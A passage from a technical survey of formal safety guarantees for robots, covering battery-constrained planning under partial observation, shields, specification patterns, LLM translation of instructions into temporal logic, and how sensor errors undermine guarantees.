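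Partial observation makes these problems harder. In *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) prove that deciding whether a robot can reach its target at finite expected cost without ever running out of energy is EXPTIME-complete. This means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as it does without the energy limit. An algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost if all costs are positive, but no algorithm can do so in every case if costs can be positive or negative, which earlier work had already proved for POMDPs without energy limits.

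One method makes the battery level part of the state, which multiplies the number of states. A maze with 835 states grew to 5,163 with a 10-unit battery and to 8,882 with a 15-unit one. The resulting policies can still be simple. In a smaller maze, a robot following a five-node decision tree drove forward if it had at least 3 units of battery left and otherwise turned left or right depending on its probable position. The tree's average cost was about 53, compared with 21 for the full policy of 537 entries and 954 for choosing at random among the allowed actions.

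A battery's finite capacity makes it easier to decide whether a robot can avoid running out of energy. *The Fixed Initial Credit Problem for Partial-Observation Energy Games is Ack-complete* (2015) considers games in which a player with partial observation must keep an energy level with no upper limit from dropping below zero. The time needed to decide whether the player can win grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials.

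### Threshold levels and the shield

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, extend the consumption model to robots that can't see their state. Let C(s, a) be the charge that action a uses in state s. If the level is ℓ, the new level is:

- ℓ − C(s, a), if s is not a charger and the result is at least 0;
- capacity − C(s, a), if s is a charger and the result is at least 0;
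- "exhausted" in all other cases, and permanently.

Recharging therefore takes effect as the robot leaves the charger, and a robot that arrives with exactly 0 units has survived.

The method uses the belief support instead of the full belief. The belief support is the set of states with probability above zero, given the robot's observations and actions. In the earlier example, where a person was at 0.4 m with probability 5% and at 0.7 m with probability 95%, the belief support contains both positions and ignores the percentages. This is enough for a hard limit, which has to hold in every possible case. But the method is useful only if the sensor's errors have a firm bound. If the errors follow a bell curve, any reading is possible in any state, so readings never rule out a state.

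The threshold level of a belief support is the lowest battery level from which some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and never empties the battery, whichever state in the support is the true one. If a full battery isn't enough, the threshold is infinite.

These thresholds determine a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before the planner can choose them. The shield allows an action only if the resulting battery level would meet the threshold of the new belief support for every state in the current belief support and every observation that might follow. The shield is therefore a table with one minimum battery level for each belief support and action. It is exact, meaning that it never blocks a policy that is certain to reach the goal safely.

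A robot can get stuck at some chargers, where it survives but never reaches its goal. In one of the paper's examples, this can happen when the robot takes the wrong action in one of two states that look identical but require opposite actions. The algorithm finds such chargers, stops counting them as places to recharge, and recalculates the thresholds, repeating these steps until nothing changes.

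The table can be enormous because n states have up to 2ⁿ possible belief supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by combining smaller shields, each with a limit on the size of the belief support.

### A robot that doesn't know which aisle it is in

Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't know whether it is in aisle A, 3 units from the charger, or in aisle B, 5 units away. It will recognise the charger when it gets there, and with a full battery it can always complete its delivery.

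If the charger is straight ahead in both cases, the threshold is 5 units, even if the robot is 99% sure that it is in aisle A. A side trip that uses 2 units and returns to the same spot therefore requires 7 units. With 6 units, the shield blocks the side trip, although it would be harmless if the robot is in aisle A.

Suppose the robot can use 1 unit of energy to scan a shelf label that identifies the aisle. With 6 units, the shield allows the scan, because the remaining 5 are enough to reach the charger even from aisle B. If the label shows aisle A, the robot can make the side trip after all. With only 5 units, the shield blocks the scan, and the robot has to go straight to the charger.

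The threshold can also be higher than either distance. Suppose the charger is 3 units to the left if the robot is in aisle A but 5 units to the right if it is in aisle B, and there is no label to scan. The plan that works in both cases and uses the least energy in the worst case is to go 3 units left and, if there is no charger there, come back and go 5 units right. This can take 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 units of energy, but the battery holds only 10, so the threshold is infinite even though the charger is never more than 5 units away. With a label to scan, the threshold is 6.

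### Experiments with the shield

Ajdarów and colleagues combined their shield with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action, and compared the combination with POMCP alone. In the "tiger" task, an agent must guess which of two doors hides a tiger. Listening uses 1 of the agent's 10 resource units, and at each recharge there is a 20% chance that the tiger switches doors, which makes what the agent has heard misleading. In the underwater task, a vehicle crosses a grid with a position sensor that may report a neighbouring cell. In the Manhattan task, an electric car drives through streets where hidden traffic conditions affect how much charge it uses.

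| Task | Kept its charge, with shield | Kept its charge, no shield | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, unreliable hearing | 100% | 86.8% | 57.3% | 48.5% |
| Underwater, 8 × 8 grid | 100% | 61% | 98% | 60% |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 grid | 100% | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| Manhattan | 100% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

The shielded planner never ran out of charge. Computing the shield took 65 seconds for the Manhattan model (22,434 states) and about eight minutes for the largest underwater grid (only 400 states).

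The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unshielded planner, which didn't track its battery level and was penalized no more for running out than for missing the goal. A planner with a heavier penalty for running out might have done better. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the shielded car's lower success rate in Manhattan to a fast route that has a small risk of running out and that only the unshielded car takes. This is plausible, but with 100 runs each, a difference of six percentage points could also be due to chance.

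The shield guarantees survival at every step and keeps the goal reachable, but it does not guarantee that the planner will reach it. A planner that explores poorly can keep recharging until time runs out, as the 50% success rate in Manhattan suggests.

### What an inaccurate battery gauge changes

These results assume that the robot knows its battery level exactly and never mistakes another place for a charger. For a gauge accurate to within ε units, Ajdarów and colleagues suggest subtracting ε from the reading, which is equivalent to raising every threshold by ε. If the gauge can be off by 1 unit, the robot that needs 5 units to reach the charger must set off while the gauge shows at least 6. If it has to rely on the gauge at the charger too, a full battery counts as only 9 units, and a trip that needs 10 is no longer possible.

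This correction requires a firm bound on the error. If the gauge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.5 units, about 2% of readings are more than 1 unit too high.

An inaccurate gauge also makes it harder for the robot to work out where it is. In the paper's full definition, the belief support excludes any state that doesn't match the exact drop in charge. If a step uses 1 unit in aisle A and 2 units in aisle B, one step identifies the aisle. With a gauge that can be off by 1 unit, the difference between two readings can be off by 2, so the same step may no longer identify the aisle. A robot that kept using the exact rule could exclude the aisle it is in. It needs a looser rule, which leaves more states in the belief support and can raise the thresholds by more than ε.

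### Energy, time and communication in recent work

In *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plan for a vehicle that carries goods between warehouses and can be redirected by a person without warning. In one example, the vehicle has 5 units of energy left and uses 2 to move towards a charging station. It either reaches the station and recharges or ends up elsewhere with 3 units. They treat the probability of ending up elsewhere as known, but plan for the worst redirections the person could make. In a simulated network of 16 warehouses, the best strategy completed the delivery with probability at least 0.811, and the software took 193 seconds to find it.

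The vehicle always knows where it is, but the rule that it must never run out of charge does not prevent it from being stranded. The planner disables any move that would use more charge than is left, and the strategy may stop. A vehicle with 1 unit left in a place where every move uses 2 therefore satisfies the rule, even though it can't move. Ajdarów and colleagues avoid this by requiring the goal to remain reachable.

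Other work ensures that the robot can always get back to a charger. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) requires each robot in a fleet to reach the charger with a reserve left. Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control*, enforce a similar rule with a control barrier function. The current charge must always cover the energy needed to reach the charger by a safe path, plus a reserve.

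The test used four wheeled robots in a 4 m square. The robot with the least charge went to the charger first. When another ran low later, two robots moved out of its way, although this took them away from their own task. No robot fell below its reserve, either in this test or in 100 simulations with ten robots each. However, the physical robots' battery levels were simulated, and 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The controller also uses the robot's average expected motion to calculate the energy needed for the return trip, so the limit partly depends on an average, even though it is meant to be hard.

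Sensors use energy too. *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) plans which sensors to switch on at each step to minimize energy use while keeping the risk of losing track of the robot's position within a limit. The robot must still reach its goal, so this is close to min-consume with an added risk limit.

*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) trained a simulated robot with partial observations to visit two places in turn by set deadlines. The robot learned the task but still occasionally missed deadlines. Models of communication limits can be even less realistic. *EARS-Info* (2026) simulates a team of battery-powered search robots and records when a robot loses contact, but the robots keep sharing one map without delays or bandwidth limits.

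## Where do the formulas come from, and how often are they wrong?

Before a robot can obey a requirement such as a distance rule or a battery limit, someone has to turn it into a formula. Tumova and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. A person can state the requirement in logic, or in an easier form that software converts into logic. Alternatively, software can infer the requirement from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a newer approach, the robot derives constraints from what its camera shows.

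A wrong formula usually looks as plausible as the right one. For example, Tumova and colleagues printed ¬G epoxy ("not always on the epoxy floor") when they meant G ¬epoxy ("always not on the epoxy floor").

### Patterns for common missions

One remedy is to reuse formulas that somebody has already checked. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) presents a catalogue of 22 patterns, based on 245 mission requirements from robotics papers. Each pattern pairs a purpose in plain English with a formula template. Movement patterns are for visiting and patrolling places, avoidance patterns for staying away from them, and trigger patterns for reacting to events. The catalogue leaves out explicit time limits, so it has no template for "deliver within 100 steps".

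Their opening example is the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and the office. Four patterns fit it. All four accept a robot that goes to the kitchen and then the office, but they differ on other routes:

| Pattern | Formula | Office, kitchen | Office, kitchen, office | Kitchen, hall, kitchen, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | F kitchen ∧ F office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequenced Visit | F (kitchen ∧ F office) | No | Yes | Yes |
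| Ordered Visit | F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen) | No | No | Yes |
| Strict Ordered Visit | Ordered Visit ∧ (¬kitchen U (kitchen ∧ X (¬kitchen U office))) | No | No | No |

Ordered Visit has two parts. The first, F (kitchen ∧ F office), requires the robot to visit the kitchen and then the office, but it doesn't rule out an earlier trip to the office. The second, ¬office U kitchen, keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. Someone who means "kitchen first" but writes only the first part allows the route office, kitchen, office.

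Strict Ordered Visit also forbids a second visit to the kitchen before the office. With one label set per control step, even a robot that pauses in the kitchen violates it.

Menghi and colleagues tested the catalogue on 436 written requirements from two robot programming environments. Two team members who had helped write the catalogue independently chose patterns for each requirement. They found that 66 requirements didn't fit the catalogue, and at least one of them judged another 102 to be ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose different patterns for 156 of these (58%). Some of the different choices may have amounted to the same formula, since the comparison was between patterns.

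The team also reports that the patterns cover 92% of 1,251 existing formal specifications, but only after it added patterns for common cases that the original catalogue had missed. The catalogue also mistakenly omits a clause from its general template for Strict Ordered Patrolling, the one that stops the robot from returning to a place before it visits the next one. The two-location example just below the template includes the clause.

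### Structured English and demonstrations

Structured English is a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has one translation into logic. LTLMoP, a toolkit for robot missions, and PsALM, a tool that Menghi and colleagues built around their catalogue, both accept goals in this form. In PsALM, the user joins patterns with "and" and "or", and the software writes the formula. Menghi and colleagues tested ten missions on 12 random floor plans and found no errors in the formulas PsALM uses. Having software write the formula prevents mistakes such as ¬G for G ¬, but a user who doesn't notice the difference between Sequenced Visit and Ordered Visit can still pick the wrong pattern.

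Formulas can also be learned from demonstrations instead of written by hand. Tumova and colleagues cite methods that infer whole LTL formulas this way, and others that learn STL formulas or only the numbers in them. However, many formulas fit the same demonstrations. If the warehouse robot never comes closer than 0.8 m to a person in its demonstrations, a minimum distance of 0.5 m fits them as well as one of 0.8 m. Adding a run labelled as bad, with a closest approach of 0.45 m, narrows the minimum distance to between 0.45 and 0.8 m.

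Sensor error can also distort the learned limit. Suppose the robot stays 0.8 m from a person for 100 steps, and the sensor errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The smallest of the 100 readings will typically be about 0.55 m, because the worst of 100 errors is usually around 2.5 standard deviations. A learner that takes the closest reading as the limit would set it at about 0.55 m, although the robot never came closer than 0.8 m.

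### Translation by language models

Most recent work translates ordinary English with a language model. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, use the instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." The translation has three steps:

1. Find the phrases that stand for propositions, and replace them with placeholders. "Find the bookbag" becomes p₁ and "deliver it to shipping" becomes p₂.
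2. Produce the formula for the placeholders, here F (p₁ ∧ F p₂).
3. Tie each placeholder to something in the robot's own vocabulary. The robot may have no "bookbag" or "shipping", only a *backpack* and a *loading_dock*.

Other software can check the formula against a model of the robot or a recorded run only after the third step, because the placeholders have no meaning by themselves.

Translation can go wrong at the first step, marking the propositions in the English sentence. In one example from *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (Simon et al., 2025), a GPT model given this task also dropped the word "eventually", which removed a temporal operator. The paper's system, GraFT, instead uses a small model that labels every word with a number, with 0 for words outside any proposition. This model can mislabel a word but can't rewrite the sentence.

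For the second step, GraFT uses grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes a formula one symbol at a time, and before each choice the software rules out every symbol that the grammar of temporal logic doesn't allow next. This leaves at most 20 options out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. The output is therefore always a well-formed formula, but the grammar doesn't prevent errors like ¬G epoxy, which is also well-formed.

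With 2,000 training examples from each of three collections of robot instructions, GraFT translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of test sentences correctly. When it was trained on two collections and tested on the third, its accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which was left out. The collections contain thousands of sentences but only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so a model can score well on a familiar collection by reproducing formulas from its training data.

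An earlier system, Lang2LTL, lost most of its accuracy in the third step, tying placeholders to the robot's vocabulary. In the warehouse part of the test set used for *GinSign*, it got the structure of every formula right, but only 38.8% of its formulas were correct once the propositions had to refer to the right actions and objects. GinSign scored 95.0%. It first picks an action from the robot's list (five in the warehouse) and then considers only objects and places of the type that action requires. GinSign was less reliable with a new vocabulary. When the warehouse was missing from its training data, its score for choosing objects and places, which penalises both missed and mistaken matches, dropped from about 94 to 65.

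Even a correct match only connects the sentence to a name in the planner. The robot's camera may still mistake a backpack for a box, and wrong labels at run time can undermine a correctly translated formula.

The accuracy of current models depends heavily on the kind of instruction. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the same runs satisfy both. Their three test sets contain 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, handles objects and takes photos, 1,992 sentences about colours whose formulas have structures absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover.

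| Translator | Places and objects | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The classifier doesn't generate the formula as text. It classifies the instruction on fixed questions, such as whether it names a place to avoid, and assembles the formula from the results. For nested formulas, it chooses the symbols level by level, starting with the outermost operator. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, it takes about a second for the simpler instructions and seven for the nested ones. The large models need a connection to a data centre, which a rover in a mine may not have.

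If errors are independent, a robot that translates commands with 97.2% accuracy has only a 24% chance of getting 50 in a row right. The mine commands were paraphrases written by a language model, and people may phrase things less predictably.

Tumova and colleagues mention recent work that offers a guarantee that the translation from instructions to formulas is correct. If such a guarantee is statistical and based on past examples, it applies only to instructions that resemble those examples. It also defines correctness as agreement with a reference formula, which is an unreliable standard when two experts can interpret a seemingly clear sentence differently.

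### Asking the user what they meant

When a sentence is unclear, even a better translator has to guess what it means. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the software ask the user questions before it writes an STL formula. One model checks for missing times, numbers or conditions, and another checks for sentences with more than one reading. To locate an ambiguity, the software generates several formulas from the same sentence, translates them back into English and asks the user about where they differ.

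Compared with the best earlier system, this raised "formula accuracy" from 52.8% to 67.1% on one test set and from 57.2% to 70.7% on another. The paper uses that term for the share of symbols that match the reference position by position, so a 20-symbol formula with one badly wrong number scores 95%. A more informative test checked whether the generated formula and the reference classified sample signals the same way. They agreed on 82.7% and 84.9% of the signals, so the generated formula was wrong on about one signal in six.

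Asking questions doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, ask their own questions. Compared with translating directly, all five did better on one test set and slightly worse on the other.

The people who answered the questions had at least three years of experience with STL, so a warehouse manager might give less useful answers. In a separate test, three computer science students with basic training were right 72% of the time when judging whether a requirement was ambiguous. The software was right 93% of the time, but it had been trained on sentences that GPT-4o had made ambiguous in the same way as those in the test.

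The paper's own worked example shows how an error can survive clarification. After two questions, the requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, then x₂ will "decrease 0.5" for the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The resulting formula is

F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) ⇒ G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5).

The second half of the formula is outside the "eventually", so its 30 seconds start at time 0. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds of the run but not after the crossing. It also requires a value below 0.5 instead of a decrease of 0.5. The formula G[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2 ⇒ G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)) at least starts the 30 seconds at the right event, although it restarts them at every moment when x₁ is above 0.2.

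Users need a way to notice such errors without being fluent in logic. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents LIMP, a system that turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and a map of the relevant objects, which a person can inspect. Example runs could also help, because someone who can't read ¬office U kitchen can still say whether a robot may go to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again.

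### Constraints from a camera image

All these methods need someone to know in advance what matters. A designer may not foresee that a line of traffic cones will close off an aisle, and a robot that only avoids obstacles may drive between the cones. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) introduces CORE, a framework that gives the robot general guidelines, such as following pedestrian social norms, and derives specific constraints from camera images as the robot moves.

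A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists the safe and unsafe regions in a scene using four spatial terms: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For example, it might list AROUND(wet_floor_sign) and BETWEEN(cones) as unsafe. Image-segmentation software then finds the matching pixels, and a depth camera places them on a floor grid with 0.2 m cells. Each cell collects votes from successive images, and the software treats the cell as safe if at least half of its votes are "safe".

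A control barrier function then keeps the robot inside the safe area by limiting how fast it may approach the edge. With the settings in the paper, a robot 1 m from the edge may approach at up to 0.25 m/s, and a robot at the edge may not move past it. The software changes the planned motion only as much as needed to stay within this limit.

In CORE, a sensing failure affects the specification itself. If CORE's model fails to detect the cones, the specification has no rule about the aisle, and the robot can drive in while satisfying every constraint. By contrast, if the warehouse robot misreads a distance, the 0.5 m rule still exists, but the robot may break it.

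Ravichandran and colleagues address this with a detection function m, a cautious estimate of the probability that one new look reveals an unsafe region at a given position. If m is 0.85, two independent looks both miss the region with probability 0.15², or about 2%. But looks are rarely independent, because cones that are hard to recognise in one image are usually hard to recognise in the next. The method therefore sets aside part of the permitted risk, γ, for scenes where the model is completely unreliable, and uses a deliberately low m for the rest.

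The guarantee uses a danger score, c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not detected, and c and ℓ are positive constants. The score reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot enters such a region (r = 0). The robot must collect enough observations to keep the expected score at or below δ − γ times that maximum. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the score ever reaches its maximum by δ − γ. Adding the reserved γ gives a total risk of at most δ.

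This limits the robot's speed. The vision-language model takes about 4 seconds per image, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s can process only about two images every 4 m. Ravichandran and colleagues found settings for which the theorem gives δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of trips should be safe. This holds only if m is low enough, and they estimated m from a test on 100 images, in which the model correctly identified 85% of unsafe regions.

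CORE was tested in 60 simulated runs across a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of the runs, the planned route led somewhere unsafe and CORE had to keep the robot from going there. In the other half, the route was safe and CORE had to let the robot through.

| Method | Unsafe routes prevented | Safe routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
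| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Rules guessed by a language model before the run | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

Obstacle avoidance scored zero by design because the unsafe routes contained no physical obstacles. The comparison with rules guessed in advance is more informative because that method used the same spatial terms and controller but had no view of the scene. In CORE's two failures on unsafe routes, the model detected the danger only after the robot had gone too far.

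Ravichandran and colleagues present the 93.3% as support for the 90% guarantee, but it comes from 28 successes in 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 99%. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe routes and completed 13 of 15 safe ones. One of the four failures came from an overly cautious rule. In the other three, the software missed an object or put the constraint in the wrong place.

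## What happens to a guarantee when sensors misreport?

A formula can match the designer's intention exactly and still fail to protect people, because the robot evaluates it on sensor readings, which can be wrong. Reactive synthesis, which builds a controller that responds to events during the run, makes this dependence explicit by including the sensors in the formula. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas) applies it to a robot that moves among four regions and searches two of them for a man called Waldo.

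The method divides the propositions into two groups. Robot propositions describe what the robot controls, such as which region it is in. Sensor propositions describe what the sensors report, each as true or false. The specification then has the form

assumption ⇒ guarantee.

The assumption restricts how the sensor readings may behave, and the guarantee is what the robot must do if they behave that way. In the example, the sensor can detect Waldo only in regions 2 and 4. The assumption is that he is undetected at the start, that the reading never changes while the robot is in region 1 or 3, and that he stays detected once the robot has detected him, written G (waldo ⇒ X waldo). The guarantee is that the robot keeps visiting regions 2 and 4 until it detects Waldo and then stays where it is.

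The software treats the problem as a game. In each turn, an opponent chooses the sensor readings within the limits of the assumption, and then the robot moves. If the robot has a strategy that wins against every permitted sequence of readings, the software turns that strategy into a controller. The computing time for this restricted class grows with the cube of the number of states, whereas for LTL in general it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

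Solving the game also exposes contradictions between rules. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. The first set of rules required the robot to start herding both a dog and a cat if it sensed them together, but also forbade herding both at once, so the software found no winning strategy and produced no controller. The software can't find sensor faults this way, and the paper assumes perfect sensors.

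### One false reading

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the robot detects Waldo in region 2 and misses him in the next reading, although he hasn't moved. G (waldo ⇒ X waldo) is then false, and later readings can't change that. This makes the specification's first half false, so the specification is true whatever the robot does, even if it behaves unsafely.

In practice, the controller usually has no move for a reading that the assumption excludes. The 2009 paper replaces Waldo with Nemo, whom the sensor can detect in only four of twelve regions. If the robot senses Nemo in region 9, which is not one of the four, the controller has no valid next step and stops.

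A false reading that the assumption permits can be worse than one that stops the robot, because the failure is not visible. Nemo, unlike Waldo, may disappear at any time while the robot is in one of the four regions. If the robot finds him in region 5 and the sensor then misses him once, the controller treats this as a disappearance, switches off the camera and resumes the search. The robot leaves Nemo behind, yet the assumption still holds and the robot has satisfied its guarantee as written. A stricter assumption makes more sensor errors detectable but voids the guarantee more often.

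A robot can also satisfy the specification by making the assumption false itself. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that the robot wins the game if the environment fails to reach its assumed goals, even if the robot prevented it from doing so. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer assumes that an aisle will always become clear again, and requires deliveries only if it does. A robot that parks in the aisle forever satisfies the specification without delivering anything.

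### From a guarantee to a probability

If the sensors are imperfect, we can still ask how likely the controller is to meet its requirements. Johnson and Kress-Gazit (2011), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, introduced a way to calculate this, and Johnson and Kress-Gazit (2015), in *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors*, extended it to errors in the robot's movements. The analysis has four steps:

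1. Synthesise a controller as if the sensors were perfect.
2. Estimate from experiments or simulations how the environment changes, for example how often a door opens or closes.
3. Give each fact about the environment a second proposition for what the sensor reports, with a false positive rate (the sensor reports an open door when it is closed) and a false negative rate (it reports a closed door when it is open).
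4. Combine all this into a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a given LTL formula.

Each state of the chain records both what is true and what the sensor reports. One state might represent a robot driving at a closed door that its sensor reports as open, and another a robot waiting in front of an open door. The formula can therefore be about the door itself instead of the sensor's output. If the controller has no move for a reading, the software looks for a matching move elsewhere in the controller. If there is none, the chain enters a dead end.

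In a simple chain model of the warehouse robot, a person is in its path at 10% of steps, independently each time, and the sensor misses 1% of people. The robot drives on whenever the sensor reports a clear path. The chance of a violation is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per step, and the chance of 100 steps without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In a busier warehouse, where a person is in the path half the time, that chance falls to 61% with the same sensor, so the sensor's error rate alone doesn't determine how safe the robot is.

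The 2011 method can also leave the rates as symbols. In this example, if p is the chance of a person in the path and q is the miss rate, the chance of a safe run is (1 − pq)¹⁰⁰. For a 99% chance of a safe run when p = 0.1, the sensor can miss at most about one person in a thousand. False alarms delay the robot but don't endanger anyone. If the sensor also reports a person in 1% of clear paths, the robot makes about 0.9 needless stops per run.

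The main example in the 2015 paper is a robot that repeatedly visits three goal regions while an adversary moves around five regions between them. With perfect sensing and movement, the robot's 75-state controller guarantees that the two never share a region. The probability of avoiding the adversary within the time limit is 0.933 if the sensor is perfect but the robot sometimes fails to move as directed, and 0.891 if only the sensor is imperfect. At these error rates, a perfect sensor would help more than perfect movement.

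A robot that can never move as directed always avoids the adversary because it never leaves its starting region. As its movement becomes more reliable, its chance of avoiding the adversary falls at first, because it now has time to reach the dangerous regions. The chance starts to rise again only when about 40% of moves succeed. Sensor errors, by contrast, had little effect on whether the robot visited all three goals at least once. The same error rate can therefore affect a safety requirement far more than a goal.

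### Revising the controller

Johnson and Kress-Gazit also use the chain to suggest improvements, of four kinds:

- Add a safety rule. The software finds the states from which a violation is most likely within a few steps, works out what they have in common and forbids it. If one of two doors opens and closes often, it might suggest never using that door.
- Restrict where the robot may start.
- Improve a component. The software makes each sensor or movement slightly more reliable in the model and finds which change helps most.
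- Drop a goal, namely the one that the robot is most often pursuing when it first breaks a rule.

All four helped in the adversary example, but a new rule can also force the robot onto a worse route or make the task impossible. Suggestions can interfere with each other. Dropping G3 lets the robot avoid a dangerous corridor, unless it starts in G3 and has to leave through that corridor. The designer therefore has to approve each change. Otherwise, an automatic procedure could keep dropping goals until the robot could satisfy the specification by doing nothing.

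The calculations are slow because the software has to run the model checker for nearly every state. Finding a safety rule took 475 seconds with five regions open to the adversary and 3,526 seconds with eight. These times are acceptable for work done before the robot is in use.

### Errors that share a cause

The warehouse calculation treats sensor errors as independent, but they often aren't, as with CORE's repeated looks at the same cones or readings taken through a dirty lens. Two sensors might each be wrong in 1% of readings on average. The first makes independent errors. The second is wrong in every reading during the 1% of runs in which its lens is dirty, and makes no errors in the other runs.

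| Event | Independent errors | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings in one run are all correct | 0.00004 | 0.99 |
| Three given readings in a row are all wrong | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

If errors are independent and a single false reading can void the specification, the specification is almost certain to fail over 1,000 readings. Repeated readings work well against such errors. Requiring three "clear" readings before the robot moves cuts the chance of missing a person from one in a hundred to one in a million. With the dirty lens, most runs have no errors, but repeated readings don't help because the second and third repeat the mistake of the first.

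A Markov chain can represent the second sensor if its states include whether the lens is dirty. But the designer has to anticipate this cause and estimate how often it occurs. A test that measures only the average error rate gives 1% for both sensors.

### Robots that learn from noisy labels

Many robots learn their behaviour by trial and error instead of following a synthesised controller. In reinforcement learning, the software adjusts its policy to increase a total reward. A reward machine defines this reward for tasks with several stages. It is a small automaton that changes state when certain propositions become true, and it gives a reward for some of these changes.

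Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The machine starts in the state "no gold yet" and moves to "gold collected" when the robot digs up gold. The robot earns 1 point if it then reaches the depot. Some cells contain worthless iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably distinguish from gold, so it has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell. It therefore doesn't know for certain which state the machine is in. The paper compares three ways to keep track:

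- The naive method treats any proposition with a probability above 50% as true. One pyrite cell has an estimated 60% chance of gold, so after digging there the robot records "gold collected". The error carries over to every later step.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine and treats every label as new evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the probability of "gold collected" becomes 0.3. If it digs there again, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs it is 97%. The correct answer is still 30%, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't.
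- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history. For example, a neural network with a memory can learn from past runs that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing.

Independent updating also can't use later evidence to correct earlier estimates. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of having knocked over a carton in the dark, and the machine's state "carton damaged" is permanent. If a later scan shows for certain that the carton is intact, the probability of damage should fall to zero, but independent updating can't lower it because it only moves probability forward through the machine. Li and colleagues prove that neither this method nor the naive one can always give the right probabilities in a partially observed environment, even with the best possible labels as input, whereas temporal dependency modelling can.

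The experiments covered the mining task, two other grid worlds and a simulated robot car, and the results are averages over eight runs of each. A robot using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as one with access to the true labels and ended with a similar reward. A robot with a memory but no reward machine made little progress on any task. The other two methods did well on some tasks and badly on others.

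### Learning the machine as well

Someone has to write the reward machine in these experiments. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which instead learns the machine from noisy labels while the robot learns the task.

Their first example shows how little one reading may prove. A robot looks for coffee in an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is right is

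(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

False alarms from the 106 empty cells make up the other 35%. The same calculation applies to any rare event. If a person is near the warehouse robot in one step out of a hundred, half the alarms from a 99% accurate detector are false.

Prob-IRM turns each noisy record of a run into ten possible clean records by drawing every label at random according to its probability. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that explains as many of these records as possible, giving more weight to those that occur often. The search runs again when the machine's predictions about whether runs succeeded are too often wrong. The method requires an error-free signal that the robot has finished the task, perhaps from a person.

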